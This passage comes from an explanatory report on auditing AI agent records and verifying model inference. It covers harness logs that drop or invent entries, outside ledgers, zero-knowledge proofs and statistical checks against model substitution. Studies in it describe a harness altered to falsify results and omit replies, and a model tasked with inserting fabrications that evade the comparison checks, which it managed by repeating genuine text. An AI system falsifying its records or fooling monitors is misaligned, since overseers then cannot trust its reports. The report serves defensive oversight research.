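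A language model scored each framework three separate times on each property. A model from another company also found no framework that met the standard. Human reviewers agreed with the first model on 26 of 33 other scores but did not check this finding. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then changed the code of one harness, Aider, so that it falsified its record as it wrote it. In 14 runs, Aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph, not written by the model, reporting that every test had passed. A hash chain over the record verified in all 28 runs, because it was computed over whatever Aider wrote.

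Omissions also happen without sabotage. In 28 runs of SWE-agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, but SWE-agent's records lack 37 of them, or 9%. The gaps occurred in 19 of the runs. SWE-agent dropped 21 calls because the model had sent several at once and 14 because they contained a setting SWE-agent does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two. Sealing the files afterwards would have preserved the gaps.

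### What careful readers notice

A reader might still notice that something is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. Eight tasks recreated faults from production systems, and six came from a public collection of real software bugs. Three models then read the 140 records and answered questions about what the agent had done, what had caused the fault and whether anyone had altered the record, citing passages as evidence.

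Of the three readers, Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. None did so in more than 17% of runs when given only the final code. The readers described 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as corroborated, meaning backed by more than the agent's own account, but a mechanical check of who had written each passage supported this for only 41% to 69%. The check counted tool output that the harness itself had recorded as corroboration. Only 16% to 22% of the passages came from material the harness had not written.

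For the question about tampering, a script made 115 altered copies of the records. It deleted a message in 46 copies, rewrote one in 28 and inserted one in 41. The researchers refined the script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and altered versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. Twenty people also judged the copies, and each copy received three verdicts.

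| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged | Copies with a deletion flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% | 35% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged 42% of the untouched records as altered. DeepSeek flagged records with a deletion about as often as untouched ones.

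The researchers also asked two of the models whether the records from the falsified Aider runs were faithful. Claude doubted all 14 records with the invented paragraph, and each time it pointed to the right sentence, because the record contained no output from the tests described there. It doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 11 of 14 honest records and only 8 of the 14 with a missing reply. The samples are small, but the results fit the theory. A reader may notice that an invented claim lacks the expected support, but an omission may leave nothing odd in the record. A better reader could catch more of the careless deletions, but by Lemma 1 no reader can detect an omission that leaves the same record as an honest run.

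### Comparing two records in both directions

Dai and colleagues therefore added a *second writer*, a party or component outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they placed recorders at both points. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply. A monitor logged every process that started and every file that changed. They kept both sets of entries in a hash-chained ledger outside the harness.

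To compare the harness's record with the ledger, a program first splits it into units. Each unit is a message from the model, the contents of a tool call, or a tool's output as the harness sent it to the model. The program then makes two checks:

- The *query* takes each unit in the ledger and looks for it in the harness's record. A unit it cannot find is an omission.
- The *reverse check* takes each unit in the harness's record and looks for it in the ledger. A unit it cannot find is an invention or a rewrite.

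In an invented version of the clinic's case, the comparison might produce this result:

| Unit | In the outside ledger | In the firm's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model requests a transfer to the supplier's old account | Yes | No | Omission |
| Model requests a transfer to the new account | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Supplier database returns the new account number | No | Yes | Invention or rewrite |

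The program looks for matching text, so nobody has to judge whether a message seems plausible. It needs a short splitting rule for each harness's file format, and exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. For example, a run's final tool output never goes back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it.

The reverse check also doesn't cover prompts that a harness writes, because no outside recorder captures where they come from. The confirmation under the clinic manager's name might be one of these prompts. If the firm's software inserted it into the conversation, the proxy would have recorded that the model received it, but not whether the manager had typed it.

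### How well the comparison worked

The two checks found the falsehood in all 28 falsified Aider runs. A harder test used 115 altered records from runs driven by DeepSeek's model, and the program checked each record without the original for comparison. It reported 109 of the 115 alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 inventions.

The false alarms in that test are harder to interpret. The reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. It flagged one after they added exemptions for patterns they found in those records.

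To remove this doubt, they fixed all the rules and exemptions before running 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 and three of the harnesses. The checks detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The query correctly reported omissions in 15 of those records, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. One of the two missed alterations changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's final tool output, which the exemption covers.

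The reverse check flagged all 199 unaltered records when the researchers compared them with the ledger of a different run, so its lack of false alarms did not come from lax rules. When they later tested the other two harnesses under the same rules, the checks flagged 52 of 56 alterations, and the reverse check again raised no false alarms. Five of the 52 counted only after the researchers decoded a database export that their planned scoring script could not read.

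They also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add an undetectable fabrication to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. All 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the text, not how many times. This matters for payments, where a second copy of a genuine transfer request would be a serious falsehood. A stricter rule, which generally lets each ledger entry support only one unit, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

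The overhead was modest. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, although the prototype stored 2.78 times as much because it kept every rewritten version of some files.

The benefit came from the mechanical comparison, since giving the ledger to the model readers barely changed how often they named the fault. All the tasks were programming jobs limited to seven minutes each, and a script made most of the alterations. A bookkeeping agent that works for months across a mailbox, a bank and an accounting system would need recorders in more places, and nobody has measured how well the method works for such an agent.

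### When the second writer is not independent

If the second writer also agrees to leave out payment c, the two records match and both checks pass. The two-histories argument then applies again, with the second writer as part of the audited party. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for investigating systems of several agents. It accepts that a dishonest recorder cannot be defeated within one trust domain (a group of systems under the same control), and that a record from another domain can only expose an inconsistency.

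*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) moves the record outside the operator's control. The service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log. This works only if at least one of the services is honest. For the clinic, the bank would be a better second writer than another department of the bookkeeping firm, because it has less reason to help the firm hide a payment.

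A shared administrator can undermine the second writer even if the two writers don't collude. In the Hearsay prototype, the database refused to let the recorders change or delete rows, but its owner could remove that protection or empty the table. At first the harness could also use the database account that both recorders shared, so it could have added false rows under the other recorder's name. None of the harnesses did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues separated the accounts and blocked every network route except the proxy, which restrained the harness but not the operator who set it up.

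To guard against the operator, Dai and colleagues checked the ledger against the provider's own copy of the traffic. They retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from those runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. In the later runs with the other two harnesses, OpenAI returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. They accept that without such a copy, the ledger is only a consistency check under the operator's control. In the clinic's dispute, the provider is also under suspicion, but a match would still be strong evidence because the firm and the provider blame each other and neither could have changed the other's copy.

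*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component outside the harness that signs an agent's requests to other services and records each one. Every signed request includes the latest hash of that record, so each service receives a checkpoint. An administrator can still switch the component off, but it sends a signed signal at regular intervals, so an interruption would leave a provable gap. If the gap lasted an hour, the clinic would know that recording had stopped, but not what the agent did during that time.

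Numbered entries can reveal smaller gaps. In HANSARD, recorders outside the agents number each event on a channel, so a log that jumps from 41 to 43 is missing an entry. The numbers help only if the event reached the recorder. A harness that numbers its own entries can leave out an action and use its number for the next one, so no gap appears.

### Actions that never pass the second writer

An honest and independent second writer can still miss a falsification if it records at the wrong point. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failed test results to passes before either the model or the record received them. The model side of the ledger accurately recorded the false message. The monitor had separately logged the exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. This exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.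 Similarly, if the firm's harness gave the model a false account number and wrote the same number in its log, a record of the model's traffic would match the log. To detect the false number, the clinic would need a record from the supplier database itself.

A single logged step can include actions that the log doesn't show. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that runs a helper script, which reads the user's secret keys and uploads them. The agent's record contains only the command that ran the script. Their system monitors the operating system instead and records every program, file and network address involved. They call this evidence complete at the operating-system boundary. It doesn't cover events on other computers, so a monitor on the firm's computer could record a connection to the bank but not what the bank did next.

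Figuera's receipts have a similar gap. An agent that never contacts a participating service leaves no receipts, so its owner cannot tell whether it was idle or acting elsewhere. Figuera put adoption by services in 2026 at zero. Even with wide adoption, a log's operator could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would verify. The owner could guard against this by downloading the whole log, querying several independent logs, or requiring the operator to sign a statement that the list is complete.

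The problem is older than AI agents. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose members may not trust one another. Each computer keeps a secure record of the messages it sends and receives. The system is guaranteed to detect a fault only if a correctly working computer observes its effects.

Sardianos and colleagues propose that an operator publish, before the system starts, a signed list of the channels it will record and the known channels it will not. An investigator could then distinguish missing evidence from evidence that nobody planned to collect. With such a list, the firm might be able to support the claim that its agent made no unapproved payment from the clinic's bank account in March, because the bank sees every payment from that account and an outside system could hold the approvals. The broader claim that the agent did nothing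 unapproved in March would fail if even one channel on the list had no recorder.

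## Can a provider prove that a given model wrote a given answer?

A recorder between the harness and the AI company could preserve the model's reply from March, but it could not show whether the advertised model or a cheaper substitute had produced it. A cryptographic proof can show this. The provider publishes a commitment to its model once and then sends a proof with each answer. No one can feasibly produce a valid proof for an answer that the committed model does not give. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses ranging from consumer products to checking whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

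*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the claim to be proved as y = F(W, x, r). Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and W is the model's weights. The seed r fixes every random choice of words, and F is the full procedure for computing an answer. The *verifier*, who checks the proof, knows x, y, r and the commitment to W, but does not need W itself.

### From weights to a checkable proof

The published systems differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

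1. Engineers rewrite the model in exact integer arithmetic, so that each input has only one correct output.
2. The provider encodes the integer weights, hashes them into a Merkle tree and publishes the root as its commitment. It does this once per model.
3. For each answer, the provider's software (the *prover*) runs the integer model, records the intermediate values and commits to them too.
4. The prover shows that these values fit together, which means that every matrix product is correct and every rounding step and non-linear function follows the published rules.
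5. The verifier checks the proof against the prompt, the answer and the commitment.

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a separate pass through the network for each. Once the answer exists, the prover needs only a single pass over the prompt and answer together to get the model's choice at every position, and then has to show that each choice matches the next token. Even so, for 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Sable commits to about 600 billion values.

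The encoding in step 2 makes small changes easy to find. If the Merkle tree held the plain weights, a cheat could alter a few of them, and a verifier checking random positions would probably miss the change. Sable therefore doubles the length of the data with a Reed–Solomon code, a type of error-correcting code. Any two different sets of data then have encodings that differ in more than half of their positions, so checking 153 random positions is very likely to expose a substitution.

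### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of a model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check a matrix product that takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices.

Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A dishonest prover claims that the product is a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The verifier picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. If C were the product, the two results would agree for every r.

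| Random r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (2, 3) | (104, 236) | (104, 239) | Error caught |

The first choice misses the error because it multiplies the wrong entry by zero. If the verifier draws each number in r from p possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in a billion when p is two billion.

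The test needs about 3n² multiplications for n-by-n matrices, while ordinary multiplication needs n³. At n = 5,120, the width of the model that Solberg tested, that is 79 million instead of 134 billion. But the verifier still has to read all three matrices. In a language model, one of them may contain secret weights, and the others contain intermediate values that only the provider has.

### The sumcheck protocol

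Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published a method in 1992 that removes this difficulty. Their *sumcheck protocol* checks a claim of the form

c = Σ g(x₁, …, xₙ), summed over every choice of x₁, …, xₙ from {0, 1}

Here c is the claimed total and g is a polynomial. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind. The entry 43 in the example is 3 × 5 + 4 × 7. The polynomial a(x) = 3 + x gives 3 and 4 when x is 0 and 1, and b(x) = 5 + 2x gives 5 and 7. The claim is therefore that g(x) = a(x)b(x) adds up to 43 over x = 0 and x = 1. The check runs as follows:

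- The prover sends g(x) = 15 + 11x + 2x².
- The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 15 + 28 = 43.
- The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and computes g(10) = 325.
- The prover opens its commitments to show that a(10) = 13 and b(10) = 25. Their product is 325, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claimed 44 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 15 + 12x + 2x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 44. At x = 10 this gives 335, which does not match. Two different quadratic polynomials can agree at no more than two points, so the false claim passes only if the verifier happens to pick one of those points.

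The protocol has one round for each variable, and longer sums need more variables. Each round replaces one variable with a random number and halves the number of terms, so a sum of 5,120 products takes 13 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only the value of each matrix's polynomial at one random point. The prover can reveal that value and prove that it fits the commitment, so the verifier doesn't need to see the weights.

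The prover must not be able to predict the random numbers. To avoid a live exchange, the software derives each one from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, which is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The proof is then an ordinary file that the clinic could check months after the payment and pass to an insurer, who could check it too.

### Rounding and lookup tables

Between matrix products, a model rounds numbers and applies non-linear functions such as the exponential. The prover handles both with *lookups*, showing that a value appears in a fixed public table. To prove that 43 divided by 8 rounds to 5, it shows that 43 + 4 − 8 × 5 = 7 is in a table of the numbers from 0 to 7. An answer of 6 would give −1 and 4 would give 15, so only 5 passes. For the exponential, the table lists each permitted input with its output.

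Sable needs about 108 billion lookups to prove 4,096 tokens. It checks them all at once using LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck published in 2022. LogUp turns each looked-up value a into the fraction 1/(Z − a), where Z is random, and adds the fractions. It compares the total with a similar sum over the table, which counts each row's fraction once for every time the prover used that row. A value that isn't in the table adds a fraction with no match in the table's sum.

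Proof systems work with remainders after division by a prime number p, so p copies of the same false fraction add up to zero and go undetected. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, far below the number of lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into 103 groups, each with fewer than p lookups, and checks that no other calculation can exceed p and wrap around unnoticed.

### Why the model has to change

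Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) may change the order depending on its software and on how many requests it handles together. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and every later token may then differ.

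A proof needs one definite answer to check. Engineers could fix the order of every step and simulate the floating-point rounding inside the proof, but *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) found that this could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. The main proof systems therefore replace the model with an integer version. Sable rounds the weights and the inputs to most matrix products to whole numbers between −127 and 127, with a separate scale for each group of values, and looks up the non-linear functions in tables.

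The integer version of a model is less accurate than the original. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The figure was 95.5% for FP8, an 8-bit format that providers already use. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 8.3% with the integer version and 0.7% with FP8. The integer version's test scores fell less, from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems.

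A model's behaviour can change in ways that its scores don't show. After Solberg converted another model, Qwen3-32B, 527 of its 1,319 answers to the arithmetic problems opened in a rambling step-by-step style, compared with 92 of the original's.

Yoon and colleagues tested nine models and found that the precision of activations, the values computed during a run, mattered much more than the precision of the weights. Solberg's results fit this. Sable uses 8 bits to store the activations that the model compares to decide which earlier words to attend to. Using 12 bits would remove 37% of the gap in perplexity, but Solberg estimates that it would also add 30% to 68% to the proving time.

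In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) raises the more basic objection that the integer model is not the model customers use. If a provider serves the floating-point version, the two will sometimes disagree, and an honest provider will then have no valid proof for its answer. The clinic could not tell this failure from cheating, and the pattern of failures could leak information about the hidden computation. Song's system keeps the floating-point model and proves only random samples of its work, which means tolerating some wrong computation.

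Solberg's solution is to serve the integer model itself. With 32 requests at once, Sable's serving software generated text at 79% of the speed of an FP8 version and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. A provider would have to accept this loss of speed and accuracy for every answer it might later need to prove.

### From zkLLM to whole answers

zkLLM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024, brought zero-knowledge proofs to models of useful size. By Solberg's account, it took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU to prove one run of LLaMA-2-13B on 2,048 tokens, after 986 seconds to commit to the model. It kept the weights hidden, but it did not define exactly how a provider's integer model had to behave. It may also have proved less than a full answer. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, describe it as covering only parts of the computation, such as the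 softmax function that turns scores into probabilities.

DeepProve covers every token a model generates in response to a prompt. It generated proofs for about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Checking a proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable parts, one for each basic operation, so engineers can assemble a proof for a new model without designing it from scratch.

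Companies have started to commercialize the idea. On 11 August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had solved a problem people considered impossible. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable's technical post limits the system to a window of 16,000 tokens and integer versions of the matrix products, though the company calls both limits temporary. The company labels its benchmarks, run on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, as alpha results. Attestable's window is much longer than FlashProve's, but early results from a company raising money deserve more caution than a system that outsiders can run.

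### FlashProve

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it as open-source software on 2 November 2026. It can prove that an answer came from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, which means it uses only some of its parameters, about 16 billion, for each token. FlashProve is a zero-knowledge system, so a provider could use it without revealing the model's weights.

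Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve runs at about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The provider needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, because each proof uses up a little of the randomness that hides the weights.

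Across the test runs, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running an ordinary FP8 version of Maverick on eight H100s. At the heaviest load, it took about 94 times as much. Song notes that the baseline is the time a server needs to read a prompt. A single proving pass can cover both the prompt and the whole answer. Because generating text takes longer per token than reading it, the multiple should be lower for long answers proved this way.

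By default, however, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. According to Solberg, whose Sable is a competing system, the proof shows that this token is the model's most likely continuation of a 1,024-token window. FlashProve proves 24 such windows in 223 seconds, so the rate of 110 tokens per second mostly counts text that the model read. It checks about one answer token every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than "most likely".

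FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as if it were complete. For the clinic, a missing second half could matter as much as a wrong word, for example if that half warned that the account was new.

The integer version of Maverick gave a different most likely next token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A provider that served the original could not prove the tokens at those positions under the default setting. Anthropic did not test how the conversion affects task performance.

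The strongest feature of FlashProve is its formal verification. The team wrote the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, and proved three properties:

- an honest prover can convince the verifier
- a dishonest prover almost certainly cannot
- the proof reveals nothing about the hidden weights

The release includes a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them. The prover is not formally verified. A bug in the prover should not make a sound verifier accept a false answer, but it could leak information about the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic calls the system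 "intermediate progress".

### Sable

Sable, which Solberg built at MoonMath.ai and also released in November 2026, covers more of the answer. Its proof includes every generated token and the rule for when the model stops, so a provider cannot cut an answer short. If the model samples its words at random, the proof also shows that it used the agreed seed. The customer contributes a random value to that seed, which keeps the provider from choosing the seed itself to get an answer it likes. The provider could still refuse requests until it received a value that suited it, so customers would need to count refusals.

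Solberg measured Sable on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, with prompts of random text and 16 generated tokens. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, which costs 6.4 cents if the GPU rents for $2.50 an hour. A run of 16,384 tokens took 397.5 seconds and cost 28 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model in Sable's own serving software, but about 90 times as long as running an FP8 version in standard software. The second comparison is closer to the one for FlashProve, and it gives the two systems similar overheads.

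| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Parameters used per token | 16 billion | 32.5 billion |
| Text covered by one proof | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Part of the answer checked | One token by default | All tokens, sampling and stopping |
| Proving time | 223 seconds for 24 proofs | 92.5 seconds |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB (141 MB) |
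| Checking time on one core or thread | About 21 seconds | 18.8 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Same most likely token as the original | 91% to 93% of positions | 86.3% of positions |

The last row compares different models, and some of FlashProve's texts differed from Sable's, so the row does not show which conversion is better.

Sable's main weakness is that it is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that a customer could recover all of them from about 19,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits open models, and auditors who can handle large proofs. Solberg plans to shrink the proofs and hide the weights with a second proof, which shows that Sable's verifier accepted the first, but has built only part of this.

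An honest Sable prover can also fail if an intermediate value falls outside the range that the integer model allows. This did not happen in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences that Solberg designed to trigger it, but someone who knew the weights might still find an input that does.

### What a valid proof establishes

A valid Sable proof shows that the committed integer model produces exactly this answer from this prompt, seed and set of rules. Solberg puts the chance of a false claim passing at about 2⁻¹⁰³ for each attempt. FlashProve's default setting proves only that a given token is the committed model's most likely continuation of a given text. If the AI company had proved its March reply in either way, the bookkeeping firm could no longer blame a cheaper substitute for the tokens the proof covered.

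The two sides would still have to agree on the prompt. In April the AI company could run the invoice again without the fraudulent email, obtain the supplier's correct account number and produce a valid proof, but for a different request. The firm would need a record of its March request that the AI company also accepted, such as a copy signed by both parties. Hidden instructions make this harder, because a Sable verifier has to see the whole prompt, including any system prompt. A provider that keeps its system prompt secret could not use Sable.

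The proof doesn't reliably show when the computation ran, either. As Song explains for FlashProve-Next, such a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine carried it out. The provider could create that record after the dispute began. The proof would still show that the committed model gives that answer, but not that the model ran in March.

For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights. With a secret model, the customer learns only that an answer came from the weights behind a certain commitment, and has to trust the provider about which model that is. Solberg therefore requires a separate registry to publish the commitment. Otherwise, a provider could give one customer the advertised model's commitment and another customer a cheaper model's, as a log operator might keep two logs.

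A commitment alone does not show that anyone tested the model for safety. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that an auditor could use proofs to check whether the running model is the one that outside evaluators examined. This requires the evaluators to record the commitment when they run their tests. They also have to test the integer version, because conversion can alter how a model responds, as the change of style in Qwen3-32B shows.

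A correctly computed answer can still be false. If the agent read the fraudster's email and the model copied the account number from it, the AI company could prove that its model had run correctly, even though the number was wrong. The proof would help the company by placing the fault in the text the model received, but the clinic would still not know who let the email through.

Finally, a proof doesn't cover what happens to an answer after the model produces it. The harness may have rejected the reply or replaced the account number before it contacted the bank. To connect a proved answer to the missing €18,400, the parties would need a signed receipt for the reply and the bank's record of the transfer request.

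## What do cheaper checks of inference catch, and what do they miss?

FlashProve and Sable need roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and few providers would use that much on every answer. Methods that need less computation repeat the work without proving it, or check only random parts of it. Most of them can expose a provider that regularly serves a cheaper model, but they give weaker evidence about a single disputed answer, such as the AI company's reply about the invoice in March.

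### Running the request again

An auditor who has the model could rerun the March prompt and compare the answers, but with ordinary serving software a mismatch would prove little. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through the open model Qwen3-235B, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, *DiFR*, 2025).

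The cause is again floating-point rounding, because the order of the additions varies with the server's load, hardware and software. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests can also affect which parts of the model process a token.

Thinking Machines Lab showed that *batch-invariant* software, which adds numbers in the same order however many requests share the GPU, removes much of this variation. If a provider served its model this way, an auditor could run the request once and look for an exact match, but only with the same type of GPU and the same software. Karvonen and colleagues expect auditors to still need statistical tests, because real providers use a mixture of GPUs and their own code.

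### Fixing the random choices

Most services choose tokens partly at random, so an auditor who reruns a request can't easily tell whether an unusual token came from chance or from a cheaper model. A shared random seed removes most of the freedom in choosing tokens.

Many serving programs use the Gumbel-max method. The model gives each possible token a score, the software adds random noise to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. In this invented example, the model is choosing the next digit of an account number:

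| Digit | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.00 | 0.38 | 9.38 |
| 7 | 8.20 | 1.20 | 9.40 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |

An auditor with the same seed gets the same noise and expects a 7. If the provider's answer has a 4, the gap is only 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it has a 1, the gap is 4.10, which rounding would very rarely cause. Without the seed, the auditor couldn't rule out any of the three digits, since the model would choose 4 about 68% of the time, 7 about 31% and 1 about 1%.

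Token-DiFR, a test by Karvonen and colleagues, averages these gaps over many tokens. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass, which takes less compute than generating the answer again. With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

The researchers then altered the provider's set-up and measured how well the test noticed. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered set-up scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The strict version considers only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. These results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models:

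| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: strict | 8-bit cache: AUC | 8-bit cache: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.607 | 0.695 | 0.518 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 (4-bit quantization) makes a model cheaper to run but less accurate. Token-DiFR detected this change with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but an auditor who wants to avoid false accusations would need closer to 1,000. Compression of the cache, which stores values computed for earlier tokens, was much harder to detect. The test also missed a slight increase in randomness (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) even with 10,000 tokens, but detected it within a few thousand when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider.

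Customers of open models can run a version of this test without a seed by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most likely token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A large difference therefore shows a departure from the reference, which may be harmless. A small one isn't conclusive either, since a dishonest host could use the full model only for requests at temperature zero.

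The reply about the invoice may have been only 30 tokens long, too short to tell reliably whether the model ran with 4-bit weights. A forged account number might be easier to spot, because one swapped digit can leave a large gap. But in the tests of Llama 3.1 8B, about four in 10,000 honestly generated tokens fell outside the choices the auditor's copy of the model allowed. If the fraudster's number was in the prompt, the model might have continued it after the first swapped digit, leaving only one suspicious token. Karvonen and colleagues tested altered set-ups and simulated bugs, not forged replies.

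### Fingerprints of internal values

A provider can give an auditor more evidence per token by also sending a fingerprint of the model's activations. TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the last layer and encodes them compactly. The auditor then runs the finished text through the same model and compares the values.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantization because it uses one threshold for all models. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection that both sides generate from a shared seed. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and it needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. TOPLOC might have done better in this comparison if its own developers had tuned it.

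Fingerprints don't show how the provider chose the text. It could write any text, run the advertised model over it and send matching fingerprints. This would save no computing, so fingerprints still work well against a provider that wants to cut costs. They would not protect the clinic if the provider had inserted a false account number.

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, hide the check from the provider. Their method assumes the provider computes on a prompt it cannot read. The customer adds three tokens at random positions and compares the model's scores for them with a stored list. On the researchers' distance measure, honest reruns differed by at most 11, while a single step of further training changed the scores by at least 471. The customer needs no GPU, but a trusted party has to build the list from public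 weights, and this kind of private computation is much slower than ordinary inference.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share s of a provider's answers is bad. One random check misses them with probability 1 − s, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If the AI company sends 1% of its requests to a cheaper model and an auditor checks 300 requests at random, the auditor misses every substitution with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and so has about a 95% chance of catching the company. This assumes that a check always recognises a substitute. If it does so only half the time, each check has a 0.5% chance of finding one, and the chance of catching the company falls to 78%.

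False alarms follow the same formula. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an auditor who makes 300 checks on an entirely honest provider has a 95% chance of at least one alarm. A single alarm is therefore almost no evidence of cheating, so the auditor has to look for clearly more alarms than the three expected by chance, or pool the scores from many answers.

A clean audit doesn't show that any particular answer would pass the check. If the AI company handled 100,000 requests in March, the invoice request had a 0.3% chance of being among the 300 audited. The auditor could still choose to check it in April, but only if someone had kept the prompt, the reply and the seed.

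### Opening random parts of a recorded run

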